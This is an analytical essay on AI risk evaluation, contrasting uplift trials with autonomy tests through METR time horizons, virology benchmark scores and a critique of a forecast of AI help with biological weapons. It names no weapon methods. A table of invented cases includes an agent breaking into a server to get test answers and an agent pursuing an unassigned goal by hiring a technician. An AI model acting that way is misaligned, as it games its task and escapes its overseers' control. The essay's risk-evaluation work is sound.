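# Confusing uplift evidence with autonomy evidence in AI risk forecasts and policy messages

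## What uplift studies and autonomy tests each measure

Uplift is the change in a person's chance of completing a task when they add an AI system to the tools they already have. Researchers usually measure it with an experiment in which some volunteers get an AI system, others get only a search engine, and everyone attempts the same work. Autonomy tests measure what an AI system completes with no person helping during the task. Researchers give the system a goal and some software tools, leave it to run, and score the result. They call a system that works step by step without a person an agent.

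AI companies, forecasters and governments use both kinds of evidence to judge how dangerous a system is, and they often use one where the argument needs the other. Here is an invented paragraph from a ministerial briefing:

> The length of task that AI agents can finish on their own doubles every few months, and on that trend a person with no scientific training will be able to make a biological weapon with AI help by early 2028. A recent laboratory trial offers some comfort. Beginners with a chatbot did about as well as beginners with a search engine, so agents acting by themselves are not yet a worry in biology. Averaging the two findings, we put the risk from AI at moderate and rising.

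The opening sentence contains the *dating error*, which is to use a trend in what AI systems complete alone to put a date on what people will manage with AI help. The sentence about the laboratory contains the *reassurance error*, which is to treat a trial that found no clear benefit to people as evidence that agents acting alone pose little danger. The closing sentence contains the *merging error*, which is to treat both kinds of evidence as measures of a single risk. Any of these conclusions might be true, but each needs a linking premise, a claim that connects what a study measured to the risk it is cited for, and the briefing includes none.

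### Three success rates for one task

Uplift and autonomy can both be defined for a given task, standard of success, group of people and AI system. H is the success rate of people working with ordinary tools such as textbooks and a search engine, T is the success rate of the same kind of people when they also have the AI system, and A is the success rate of the AI system alone. Uplift is T − H, or T / H as a ratio, and autonomy is A. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) has the closest published counterpart to this notation, and argues that every study of harmful uplift should run all three conditions on the same tasks.

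Neither the uplift nor A determines the other. Two invented cases show how far apart they can be.

| Invented case | H | T | A | T − H | T / H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong agent, little used | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 1.2 |
| Good adviser, weak alone | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 8 |

An uplift trial of ordinary size would very probably detect no benefit from the strong agent, because reliably distinguishing a 5% success rate from a 6% one takes about 8,000 people in each group. Yet the same system, working alone, succeeds twelve times as often as an unaided person. Both results could occur if the volunteers type questions into a chat window and never learn that the system would do the whole job.

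With the good adviser, an autonomy test would suggest a harmless system, and yet it multiplies a person's chances by eight. Perhaps the work needs hands, or a long run of steps in which the system loses its way and a person doesn't. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) described something close to this: agents seemed to have more trouble stringing actions together than with the skill or knowledge for any single step. (METR is a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems.)

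The size of an effect also depends on whether it is reported as a difference or a ratio. A rise from 1% to 5% is fivefold but only four percentage points, while a rise from 50% to 90% is forty points but less than twofold. Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio because it allows comparison between tasks scored in different units. When H is zero the ratio is infinite, and they take this as a sign that the system has enabled someone to do a task they could not do before. That inference requires a large control group, because zero successes among 20 people are still compatible with a true H of nearly 14%. They use a separate ratio, T / max(H, A), to measure whether a person and an AI system together beat the better of the two working alone. This ratio is 0.1 for the strong agent and 8 for the good adviser.

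### How a time horizon summarises A

An autonomy test gives a value of A for each task, and there may be hundreds of tasks. The best-known way to reduce these values to one number is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method at METR with 170 tasks, which took people from about a second to 30 hours.

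They began with people. Professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, attempted most of the tasks against the clock. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded, an average that keeps one very slow person from dominating the figure. Then each AI agent attempted each task about eight times, and the researchers marked every attempt as a success or a failure and fitted a curve:

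$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the task's length, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and gives 50% at zero. Each agent has its own fitted values of h and β. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The parameter β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

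On the fitted curve, a hypothetical agent with an h of two hours and a β of 0.86 (using natural logarithms) would succeed at 80% of 24-minute tasks, half of two-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore 24 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real systems, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

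Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, define the horizon at level q as the task length t at which the success rate p(t) equals q. This definition works with any curve that falls steadily as tasks get longer, and the logistic curve is just a convenient choice. They also point out that in METR's later suite of 228 tasks, experts supplied 29% of the task lengths because METR could not get usable timings from people who attempted those tasks.

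METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the hours in an agent's horizon measure how hard a task is, and that agents usually finish several times faster than people. The value of A also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that A is 0.5 on each two-hour task. METR's example is an agent built on GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A horizon therefore does not give the value of A for the one task a minister has in mind, even in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, the fields that supply most of the tasks.

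This procedure involves people, which probably adds to the confusion, but their times are used only to measure task length. Failed attempts are excluded (on the longer tasks, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded), so the method yields no H. The people timed were experts, so an H based on their attempts would be the wrong one for a novice, someone with little training in the field. None of them worked with the agent under test, so there is no T either.

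In the podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (AXRP), Rein, a co-author of the paper, explains why it concentrates on software. METR worries most about dangers that involve programming, hacking and AI research, developers put most of their effort into these areas, and a computer can score the results. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a new round of METR evaluations. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the tasks now include much longer and more open-ended ones. In one of them, AI models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. This result also measures A, which was very low on that task.

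### What a randomized uplift trial compares

Researchers use randomized trials to measure T and H. They recruit people, randomly assign them to a group with the AI system or a control group without it, give both groups the same task and compare the success rates. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the groups comes from either the system or chance, and researchers can use statistics to estimate how large a difference chance alone could plausibly produce.

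*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations for such trials, defines them as measuring the causal effect of AI "access or use". When a trial randomly assigns access, the result for the group given access includes volunteers who barely used the AI and those who ignored its good advice. That result depends on the interface, the training and the volunteers' motivation as much as on the model.

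H is also hard to measure, because people in the control group may use AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, lists the ways this can happen. Search engines now include AI, and participants can use a commercial chatbot at home. This help raises the measured H towards T, so the trial understates the uplift. A small trial may then end in a null result, as a laboratory trial with novices did in 2026. A null result means only that the trial could not distinguish the effect from zero. Vaccaro and colleagues ask researchers who claim there is no effect to run an equivalence test, which checks whether the effect lies within bounds set in advance. They also want trials to be large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect worth worrying about, and give a fivefold ratio as an example.

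Organisations use the word "uplift" differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* compares four of them. RAND, a research institute, counts any gain in human performance from access to AI as uplift. The UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) links uplift studies to what bad actors could do. The AI company Anthropic uses the word similarly, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, without a methodological definition. OpenAI has used it for the change in performance from one model version to the next, a comparison that doesn't involve people.

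OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), for example, estimates that the success rate of the company's agents, working on their own on research tasks of two to four hours, rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI describes this unevenness by calling uplift "jagged". These figures are all values of A, and a reader who took them for T − H would wrongly think that OpenAI had compared researchers with and without agents.

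### Who intends the harm, and who does the work

Misuse is harm that a person intends and uses an AI system to bring about. Harm that no person intended, caused by the AI system's own actions, is often called loss of control. These two categories differ in whether a person intended the harm, while uplift and autonomy differ in who carries out the work. People who confuse the two distinctions pair uplift with misuse and autonomy with loss of control, and they overlook the other two combinations, uplift with loss of control and autonomy with misuse.

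| | A person does most of the work | The AI system does most of the work |
|---|---|---|
| **A person intends the harm** | A novice follows a chatbot's advice on growing a dangerous virus | A criminal tells an agent to break into a hospital's network and lock its files, then waits |
| **No person intends the harm** | An agent pursuing a goal that nobody gave it hires an unsuspecting technician to do the laboratory steps | An agent told to raise a test score breaks into another company's server to get the answers |

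The example of the criminal and the hospital is misuse carried out autonomously. An evaluation protocol that METR published in 2024 explicitly covers such cases. It applies to systems that can carry out harmful tasks from start to finish without people being the bottleneck, including when a human stole the model and set it to work. Systems that hire or manipulate people to help them also count. The protocol excludes the novice with the chatbot, and METR wanted separate evaluations for such dangers. "Autonomy-related risk" in METR's sense therefore covers three of the four cells, including one that is plainly misuse.

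*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends basing the definition of uplift on an explicit model of the risk, which seems right. It adds that a capability is neutral and becomes risky only through an actor's intentions and actions. That fits the upper row of the table well, but in the lower row no person has the intention, so a measure of how much better people perform is of little use.

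### When autonomy evidence bears on misuse

Misuse can be autonomous, so A must sometimes matter for it. It matters through delegation, in which a person hands a whole task to an AI agent and takes little further part in it. The delegation condition is that if a person can get the agent, hand it the task and have it comply, then T should come close to A or exceed it. This is because a person with the AI system can delegate the task and succeed at rate A, or use a better method if they have one.

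Suppose that a share d of the people delegate and the rest succeed at some other rate, T₀. Then

$$T = dA + (1-d)\,T_0$$

Suppose A is 0.60, as for the strong agent, and participants who don't delegate do no better than people with ordinary tools, at 0.05. T is then 0.60 if everyone delegates and about 0.33 if half do. It falls to the 0.06 in the table when d, the share who delegate, is about 2%. A null result in such a trial would therefore mostly reflect the volunteers' habits, or what the trial's rules and software let them do.

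People can raise T above A by correcting the agent's mistakes or by trying again. If attempts were independent and the person could recognise a success, an agent with an A of 0.02 would succeed at least once in 20 tries about a third of the time. But in METR's GPT-5 figures, a third of tasks failed on every run, which suggests that repeated attempts are far from independent and that the real gain would usually be smaller.

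The condition sets a lower limit on T but no upper limit. Where delegation is possible, a high A is therefore a reason to worry about misuse, but a low A is not reassuring, because the good adviser also has a low A. The same reasoning shows which premise the reassurance error lacks. If the volunteers in a trial could have handed the task to a compliant agent, chose sensibly how to work, and still did badly, then A cannot be much higher than T. Without that premise, a low T does not limit A. Even a well-founded estimate of A covers only what an agent can do when someone sets it the task, not whether it would do so unasked.

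In practice several things can break the condition:

1. The person can't get the agent, or can't pay for it. Evaluators sometimes test models that are not yet on sale, and they can be generous with computing: the 2024 protocol from METR recommends a budget of at least twice what the human labour would cost.
2. The agent refuses. For ethical and security reasons researchers mostly use harmless stand-in tasks, and success on a stand-in is no evidence of compliance with the real request.
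3. The person can't state the task. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and an automatic scorer. A novice has to write the instructions, and may not know what to ask for.
4. Part of the work is physical, and the agent has only a computer.
5. The person can't tell a good result from a bad one, or can't afford a failure. In a note by one of the main authors of the time-horizon paper, METR (2026) warns that a 50% horizon of X hours does not mean people can delegate tasks shorter than X hours. Some tasks need a success rate of 98% or more before handing them over is worthwhile. An attacker whose failed attempt would alert the police may be in that position.
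6. The person doesn't think of delegating, or doesn't trust the agent enough to leave it alone.
7. The two studies used different systems. An autonomy test may give the model tools and many hours of computing, while the volunteers in a trial get an ordinary chat window. A and T then describe different things, even if the model has the same name.

Converting a time horizon into a gain in research speed is harder when people hand over only part of the work. According to the same METR note, researchers would have to measure how long people spend writing prompts, waiting for output, checking it and doing the remainder by hand, for tasks of each length and agents of each horizon. They would need screen recordings or detailed logs from programming tools. A doubled horizon also does not mean twice as much automation, because an agent that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more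 complicated ways, and each repair will take longer.

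## One virology test, with and without a human at the keyboard

Researchers have measured H, T and A on the Virology Capabilities Test, which the pandemic-prevention non-profit SecureBio released in April 2025. Beginners scored about 5% with only a search engine and about 28% with help from AI models. Two of those models scored 38% and 44% on their own. AI help therefore raised the beginners' score more than fivefold, but they would probably have scored higher by copying the better model's answers.

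### What the test asks

Each of the 322 questions describes a virology experiment, often with a picture, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, the non-profit recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate-level research (almost six on average), and 68 of them contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited the questions double-blind, and SecureBio dropped any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. It also left out a small amount of material it considered too hazardous. The remaining methods are standard ones that researchers use every day, so a high score isn't a direct measure of danger.

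The test also has an open-ended version, but the scores here come from one in which each question lists 4 to 10 statements and the test-taker gets credit only for selecting all the true ones and no false ones. A random guess therefore succeeds between one time in 16 and one time in 1,024, and a score of 5% is not far from guessing.

Virologists averaged 22.1% on questions that SecureBio matched to each person's specialty. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except AI models and colleagues. SecureBio was surprised by the low score. It thinks the reason is that the answer key records what a few virologists agreed on, and individual experts are worse at identifying this consensus than it had expected. It also found a few questions on which AI models consistently disagreed with the key. A model that outscores the experts on this test therefore agrees with a small panel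 more often than one specialist does in up to half an hour.

### The novice study

The figures for beginners come from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models. The researchers recruited 57 novices for eight sets of biology tasks, the longest of which allowed 13 hours. Forty-seven of them, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did the coding tasks. The other ten did the written tests, including 60 questions from the Virology Capabilities Test, with up to 90 minutes for each. Most of the ten had studied subjects such as English, film or psychology.

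These ten people alternated between working with AI models and working without them. Without them, they could search the web but had to avoid Google's AI summaries. With them, they could question OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several others, and compare the answers. Every half hour they recorded their best guess and their confidence in it.

They scored 5.1% on the virology questions without the models and 27.7% with them, so T − H is 22.6 percentage points and T / H is 5.4.

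People quote a different figure from this study. Zhang and colleagues write that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). That figure covers all eight sets of tasks, and it is an odds ratio. The odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, and when AI helps, the odds ratio is always larger than the ratio of the success rates. The same analysis puts accuracy at about 5% without models and a little over 17% with them, so T / H is about 3.4. Unlike the virology result, this overall result falls short of the fivefold mark that Vaccaro and colleagues suggested.

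The exact ratio of 5.4 is itself too imprecise to rely on. Two participants took each virology question, which makes about 120 answers from ten people. If half of those came from each condition, 5.1% is about three correct answers, and two more correct answers by luck would have cut the ratio to 3.3. Chance is still unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the novices with models got about 17 right.

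### A fivefold gain and a team that loses to its own model

SecureBio reports that o3, working alone, scored 43.8% on the full test and outscored 94% of the virologists on the questions those virologists took. Gemini 2.5 Pro, also alone, scored 37.6%. The novices had access to both models. The comparison is approximate because the novices answered only 60 of the 322 questions, but it puts T well below A.

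A large uplift and a team that does worse than its model are compatible because they have different baselines. The baseline for uplift is H, which was close to zero and left a lot of room to improve. For T / max(H, A) it is o3's score, and the ratio is 27.7 / 43.8, or 0.63. The delegation formula gives another way to see it. If the novices had copied o3's answer on a share d of the questions and done the rest unaided, then

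$$0.277 = 0.438\,d + 0.051\,(1-d)$$

and d is about 0.58. They got a little under three-fifths of the gain that was available to them.

In May 2026, Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* put the virologists' 22% and the novices' 28% beside a range of 55% to 61% for the latest models working alone. Each number is fair, but the novices hadn't used those models, so readers could wrongly conclude that adding a novice halves a model's score. The novices scored 10 to 16 points below o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which they did use, compared with 27 to 33 points below the latest models. Scores for models alone have risen further since then. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* gives 67.4% for a model that the company released in August 2026 and tested without the safeguards that customers get.

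| Who answered | Score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Novices with web search | 5.1% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Virologists, in their own specialties | 22.1% | SecureBio |
| Novices with mid-2025 models | 27.7% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | 37.6% | SecureBio |
| o3 alone | 43.8% | SecureBio |
| Latest models alone, May 2026 | 55–61% | Hindustan Times |
| Grok 4.6 alone, August 2026 | 67.4% | SpaceXAI |

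A is quick to update, because a developer can run the test on each new model. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, ran 27 models ten times each on eight tests and found that the best score on the text-only virology questions more than quadrupled between November 2022 and April 2025. T takes longer to update, because the ten novices worked for two months. So the newest A will usually be compared with an older T, and the gap between them will partly reflect the time between the two measurements.

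### Where the points go

Some of the loss happens before the model answers. In the notes that Zhang and colleagues print, one participant found that the models answered differently depending on whether the prompt included the answer choices. Another asked for a laboratory procedure and then compared it with the choices, so the model did only part of the question. More than two-thirds of the questions in the virology test include an image, and a novice who typed in only the text would have left out the image, which o3 had when it took the test alone.

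Models also give conflicting answers, and someone without training is badly placed to judge between two confident explanations. On one virology question, using water was acceptable according to Claude but could make the cells come loose according to Gemini, so the participant sensibly did outside research. About half of the participants with models (51.9%) expressed doubt about which model to believe. Part of the shortfall against o3 probably comes from people using a weaker model, since Gemini 2.5 Pro handled a third of all messages.

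People also overrule good answers from models. In their notes, 83.1% of the participants with models mentioned checking what a model had told them. Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better, and they suggest that too little reliance explains part of the shortfall. The scoring penalizes this heavily, since a novice who changes one tick in a perfect answer gets no credit. Participants' confidence was also a poor guide to their accuracy. Across the tasks, those with models who said they were 100% sure were right about 45% of the time.

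Refusals probably matter less, because 89.6% of the participants with models gave no sign of trouble with safeguards. Motivation might matter more. Most people who took the written tests were hourly staff who got no bonus for correct answers, and an attacker would presumably try harder. All of these explanations rest on participants' notes and correlations. An experiment that varied one cause at a time could show how much each contributes.

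The loss also differs a lot between tests. Zhang and colleagues gave the same ten people four other written tests for which they report scores for models alone:

| Test | Novices with models (T) | Models alone (A) | T / A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% | 0.51 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 27.7% | 43.8% (o3) | 0.63 |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | 60.5% | 0.70 |
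| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% (average model) | 1.00 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 21.1% (best model) | 1.32 |

On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, the people with models beat the best model. I would not put much weight on this row, because a few participants found the exam's questions posted online, and people had up to four hours while the models got a single prompt. Without this row, T / A still ranges from about a half to one, so a forecaster who knows only A can't estimate T by applying a fixed discount.

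### A controlled study of attack plans

Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon (2026) found a similar separation outside virology. For *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, they asked non-experts to plan chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks that would cause at least 100 casualties. One group planned with ordinary web search on the first day and revised the plan with an AI model on the second. Another group had only web search, and a third had the model from the start. Specialists scored each plan's accuracy and completeness on 11-point scales and estimated its chance of success, without knowing which group it came from.

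The plans that people made with the model were sometimes rated equivalent to expert instruction, and instructions of that quality appeared across the fields. Yet Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material uplift only for radiological attacks. The instructions came from sessions with people, so their quality isn't strictly a value of A. Still, a company that had judged the model by its instructions alone would have expected uplift in fields where the comparison between groups did not confirm any. The null results in those fields don't show that uplift was absent.

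### What each score supports

When the virology test came out, AI Frontiers' guest commentary *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) argued, using only scores from models working alone, that public AI systems "now risk turning amateurs into capable threat actors". It estimated that these systems raise biological risk by orders of magnitude, because the skills of a few hundred top virologists would reach hundreds of millions of people. This argument depends on an amateur with a model performing roughly as well as the model does alone, which testing models alone can't establish.

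Ten months later, the novice study supplied weaker evidence for the argument. Amateurs with models scored lower than o3 but slightly higher than the specialists, 27.7% to 22.1%, with at least three times as long for each question. This supports the argument as far as written troubleshooting advice is concerned. The claim about orders of magnitude also assumes that a lack of such advice is the main thing stopping people who would otherwise attack. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* gives a reason to doubt that assumption. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine every year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare.

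The opposite mistake would be to take the novices' 28% as the most these models can do, since the models had already scored higher without them. The study also tests the unstated premise of the reassurance error, that people who can delegate choose sensibly how to work. Delegating was easy, since a novice only had to paste in the question and copy the answer, and 80.5% of the participants with models asked for a direct answer at least once. Novices with models still scored well below the models alone. If people leave that much of a model's ability unused on a multiple-choice question, a disappointing uplift trial is weak evidence about what an agent could do on a longer task.

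All the virology scores, for people and for models, come from a written test. SecureBio anticipates the objection that a person needs expertise to ask such detailed questions, and answers that manuals, tutorials and AI models can bring a beginner to the point of getting stuck. That may be so, but the novices in the study skipped this stage because a virologist had already noticed the failed experiment, described it and listed the possible explanations. In a laboratory, a beginner would have to do all of this and then carry out the advice by hand. A 2026 laboratory trial with 153 novices found no significant uplift.

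Coding tasks come closer to doing the work, though they are still done on a computer. *ABC-Bench* (2026) sets biology problems that require programming, and compares AI models with experienced biologists who had up to five hours for each task. Zhang and colleagues gave three of these tasks to the novices in their study who could program. On a task about breaking down gene fragments, novices with models scored 77.8%, compared with 16.7% for those without. On another task, called Evasion, both groups scored zero.

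## A 2025 forecast that dated bioweapons help from software task lengths

*AI and Biological Risk*, a 2025 blog post from Forecasting AI Futures, contains a clear example of the dating error. It estimated late 2026 as the date when AI systems would be able to help experts develop new biological weapons. Because there was little direct evidence, the post based this date on METR's measurements of the software tasks that agents complete alone. It includes the arithmetic and the author's doubts about it, so readers can compare each step with what happened.

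### How the author reached late 2026

The post gives four median dates, which depend on who gets the help and whether the weapon already exists.

| Who gets help | Weapon | Median date | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Known | Already passed | Virology Capabilities Test, experts' use of AI, an OpenAI statement |
| Novices | Known | Late 2025 | Anthropic's trial of weapons planning, company statements |
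| Experts | Novel | Late 2026 | METR's software time horizon |
| Novices | Novel | Early 2028 | Forecasts of human-level AI |

Companies had mostly tested whether their models could help novices. When Anthropic examined whether Claude Opus 4 could help experts with novel weapons, only one expert tested it. Anthropic's models also solved some of the computational biology tasks from memory, which inflated their scores. The author therefore suggested that METR's time horizon might be more informative.

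The calculation starts with GPT-5, which had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. The author assumed that horizons double every four months, as they roughly had since 2024. Two doublings take the horizon past 8 hours by about April 2026. The 80% horizon had historically been about a quarter of the 50% horizon, so an 80% horizon of 8 hours requires a 50% horizon of 32 hours. That takes two more doublings, or until about December 2026. As a formula,

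$$m = D\,\log_2\frac{h^*}{h_0}$$

where m is the wait in months, D is the doubling time, h₀ is the current 50% horizon and h* is the 50% horizon required. The exact answers are 7.2 months for 8 hours and 15.2 months for 32 hours, slightly earlier than the post's dates because the author rounded to whole doublings.

So far this is a forecast about software. The author then judged that an AI system able to complete complex 8-hour expert tasks fairly reliably could give experts advanced support with novel weapons, since it would automate much of their work cheaply and quickly. That step needs four linking premises:

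1. AI systems have about the same time horizon in the relevant biology as in software.
2. A system that completes tasks alone is about as useful to an expert who works with it.
3. Success on a computer carries over to the laboratory.
4. An 80% horizon of 8 hours is the point at which help with novel weapons becomes substantial.

METR had not designed its measurements to support any of them. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes its evaluation of GPT-5 as an assessment of catastrophic loss of control.

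### From software to biology

Thomas Kwa, who co-wrote the time-horizon paper, wrote in a January 2026 note for METR that horizons differ between fields by orders of magnitude. Horizons for mathematics are fairly similar to those for software. Horizons for tasks that require using a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models are poor at interpreting images. Kwa put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

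By the formula, if the horizon in biology is k times shorter than in software and grows at the same rate, the forecast date moves later by D log₂ k. A k of 40 to 100 would delay it by 21 to 27 months, from December 2026 to between September 2028 and March 2029. The forecast date could also be too late, since AI models already outscored specialists on written virology questions in 2025. The post gives no estimate of k, so it effectively assumes that k is 1.

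METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), published shortly before GPT-5 came out, examined fields such as self-driving and computer use. METR found similar exponential growth across fields but very different horizons, and warned that much of the data was less robust than its software data. This gives the author some support for using the doubling time from software, but none for using the software horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes.

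The growth rates could differ too. Newsroom America, summarising an MIT Technology Review article, reports that developers have improved models' coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards successful attempts. The method works less well where success is hard to define or takes a long time to verify, as when a researcher decides what to study next. Research on a novel pathogen has both problems. *How to game the METR plot* adds that METR's suite had only 14 tasks in the length range that mattered most for the leading models. Most were cybersecurity contests and machine-learning engineering, which AI companies deliberately train for.

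### From working alone to helping an expert in a laboratory

Under the delegation condition, a high A puts a lower limit on T when a person can hand the whole task to the agent. Nobody can hand a whole weapons programme to an agent that has only a computer, but the condition could still hold for parts of the work, such as analysing data or designing a sequence, if the agent complied.

For everything else, the expert and the AI system have to work together, and METR's tasks include no interaction with a person. Kwa points out that this makes even a very long horizon hard to interpret. A system with a three-year horizon might replace an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager, or it might do the whole job unsupervised, and the tests can't distinguish the two. Experts also start with a higher H than novices. If an agent completes tasks that the expert could already do, A can be high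 while T − H is small, and the benefit is mostly saved time.

Laboratory work limits how much time an AI agent can save. If computer work takes up 30% of a programme, an agent that did all of it instantly would make the programme only about 1.4 times faster, because the other 70% would take as long as before. Such an agent could double the speed only if computer work took up at least half the time. The author mentions a doubling of speed as one possible meaning of "significant" support, so the forecast depends heavily on this share. The limit is not strict, because better planning can also prevent failed experiments and so shorten the laboratory work.

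The post does consider laboratory work when estimating when AI could help novices. It describes a scenario in which an expert virologist guides people with undergraduate degrees by phone, email and video call, and notes that some steps are easier to show than to explain. Experts already have much of this practical skill, so the gap between text and laboratory work is smaller for them than for beginners. But a novel weapon would involve procedures that even the experts had not practised.

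### Eight hours of whose work?

The post calls it "reasonable" that an 8-hour horizon would be enough, but doesn't derive the figure from anything about weapons research. It also asks what "significant support" would mean.

The hours are also a problem because METR measures them on people who don't know the work well. In its FAQ, METR compares these people to a new hire or a freelance contractor with little knowledge of the project. *Against the METR graph*, Witkin's critique of the benchmark, cites a directly relevant comparison.

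METR's engineers solved problems from METR's own code 5 to 18 times faster than contractors given the same problems. At those ratios, someone who knows the project would need 27 to 96 minutes for an 8-hour METR task. The forecast requires tasks that take *experts* about 8 hours, and closing a gap of that size would take another 9 to 17 months at the author's doubling rate.

Witkin concludes that the benchmark shows almost nothing about how close AI is to replacing human workers. That goes too far, because the doubling time would not change if every task length were too long by the same factor. Witkin replies that the errors probably vary between short and long tasks, which is plausible. But even a constant error would make this forecast's date wrong, because the date depends on when AI can do tasks of a particular number of hours.

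### The software half of the forecast

METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its published results on 20 February 2026 and, after a correction in March, put the model's 50% horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes. An AI system had therefore passed 8 hours about two months before April, when the forecast expected it.

Much of that lead comes from a change in the tasks. In January, METR (2026) introduced a larger suite, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, to roughly three and a half hours, and Claude Opus 4.5's by only 11%. Starting from GPT-5's revised horizon, the author's method gives 8 hours in late December 2025 and about 11 hours by 20 February, close to the figure for Opus 4.6. The assumed growth rate held up well. This was not guaranteed, since Nguyen and Fithian found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

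The March correction concerned a term in METR's statistical model that penalised steep curves. It had made the fitted curves too shallow and inflated the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. In a note later that month, METR showed how much other reasonable choices would change the result for Opus 4.6:

| Method | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected model, all tasks | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min |
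| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | about 50 min |
| All tasks, adjusted for noise in task lengths | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min |

Only the first row is above 8 hours. The noise adjustment is very uncertain, and METR regards the choice of tasks as the largest source of error, often a factor of two in either direction. An error of that size would move the forecast date by one doubling, or four months. Uncertainty about the software horizon therefore matters much less than the switch from software to biology, which could move the date by two years.

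The 80% horizon fits the forecast less well. In METR's model,

$$h_{80} = h_{50}\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

so the author's rule of a quarter is exact only when β, the steepness of the curve, is 1. For Opus 4.6 the 80% horizon was about a tenth of the 50% horizon, which gives a β of about 0.6. If that slope persisted, an 80% horizon of 8 hours would need a 50% horizon of about 82 hours instead of 32, and the wait would be more than five months longer. Some of this gap comes from the choice of curve, which reacts strongly when a model fails very easy tasks. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success, the 50% horizon fell to 9 hours and the 80% horizon rose to just over 2, close to the author's ratio.

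In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that METR's tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts this model's 80% horizon at 4 hours, though other published estimates are closer to 3. For later models, Naam compares company data with horizons extrapolated from a general index of AI ability. The ratios imply 80% horizons of about 9 hours for OpenAI's models and 6 for Google's. On that scale, December 2026 was a good guess for when horizons would reach 8 hours, but these figures are extrapolations, and the new evaluations Kinniment and colleagues reported in November use yet another set of tasks.

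Naam mainly argues that results on real work are far lower than on the benchmark. In the company data, the 80% horizon is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed 35% of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, up from 13% in March. These tasks are in AI research, one of the fields closest to METR's tests. If an 8-hour horizon on the benchmark doesn't carry over to real AI research, it is a poor guide to how models would do on weapons research.

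### What the companies found about help for experts

OpenAI's statements in the post do not settle whether AI can help experts with novel weapons. The company had said that o3 and o4-mini could help experts plan how to reproduce a *known* biological threat, and its statement about GPT-5 was about novices. Anthropic's evidence from 2026 is more useful for judging the forecast.

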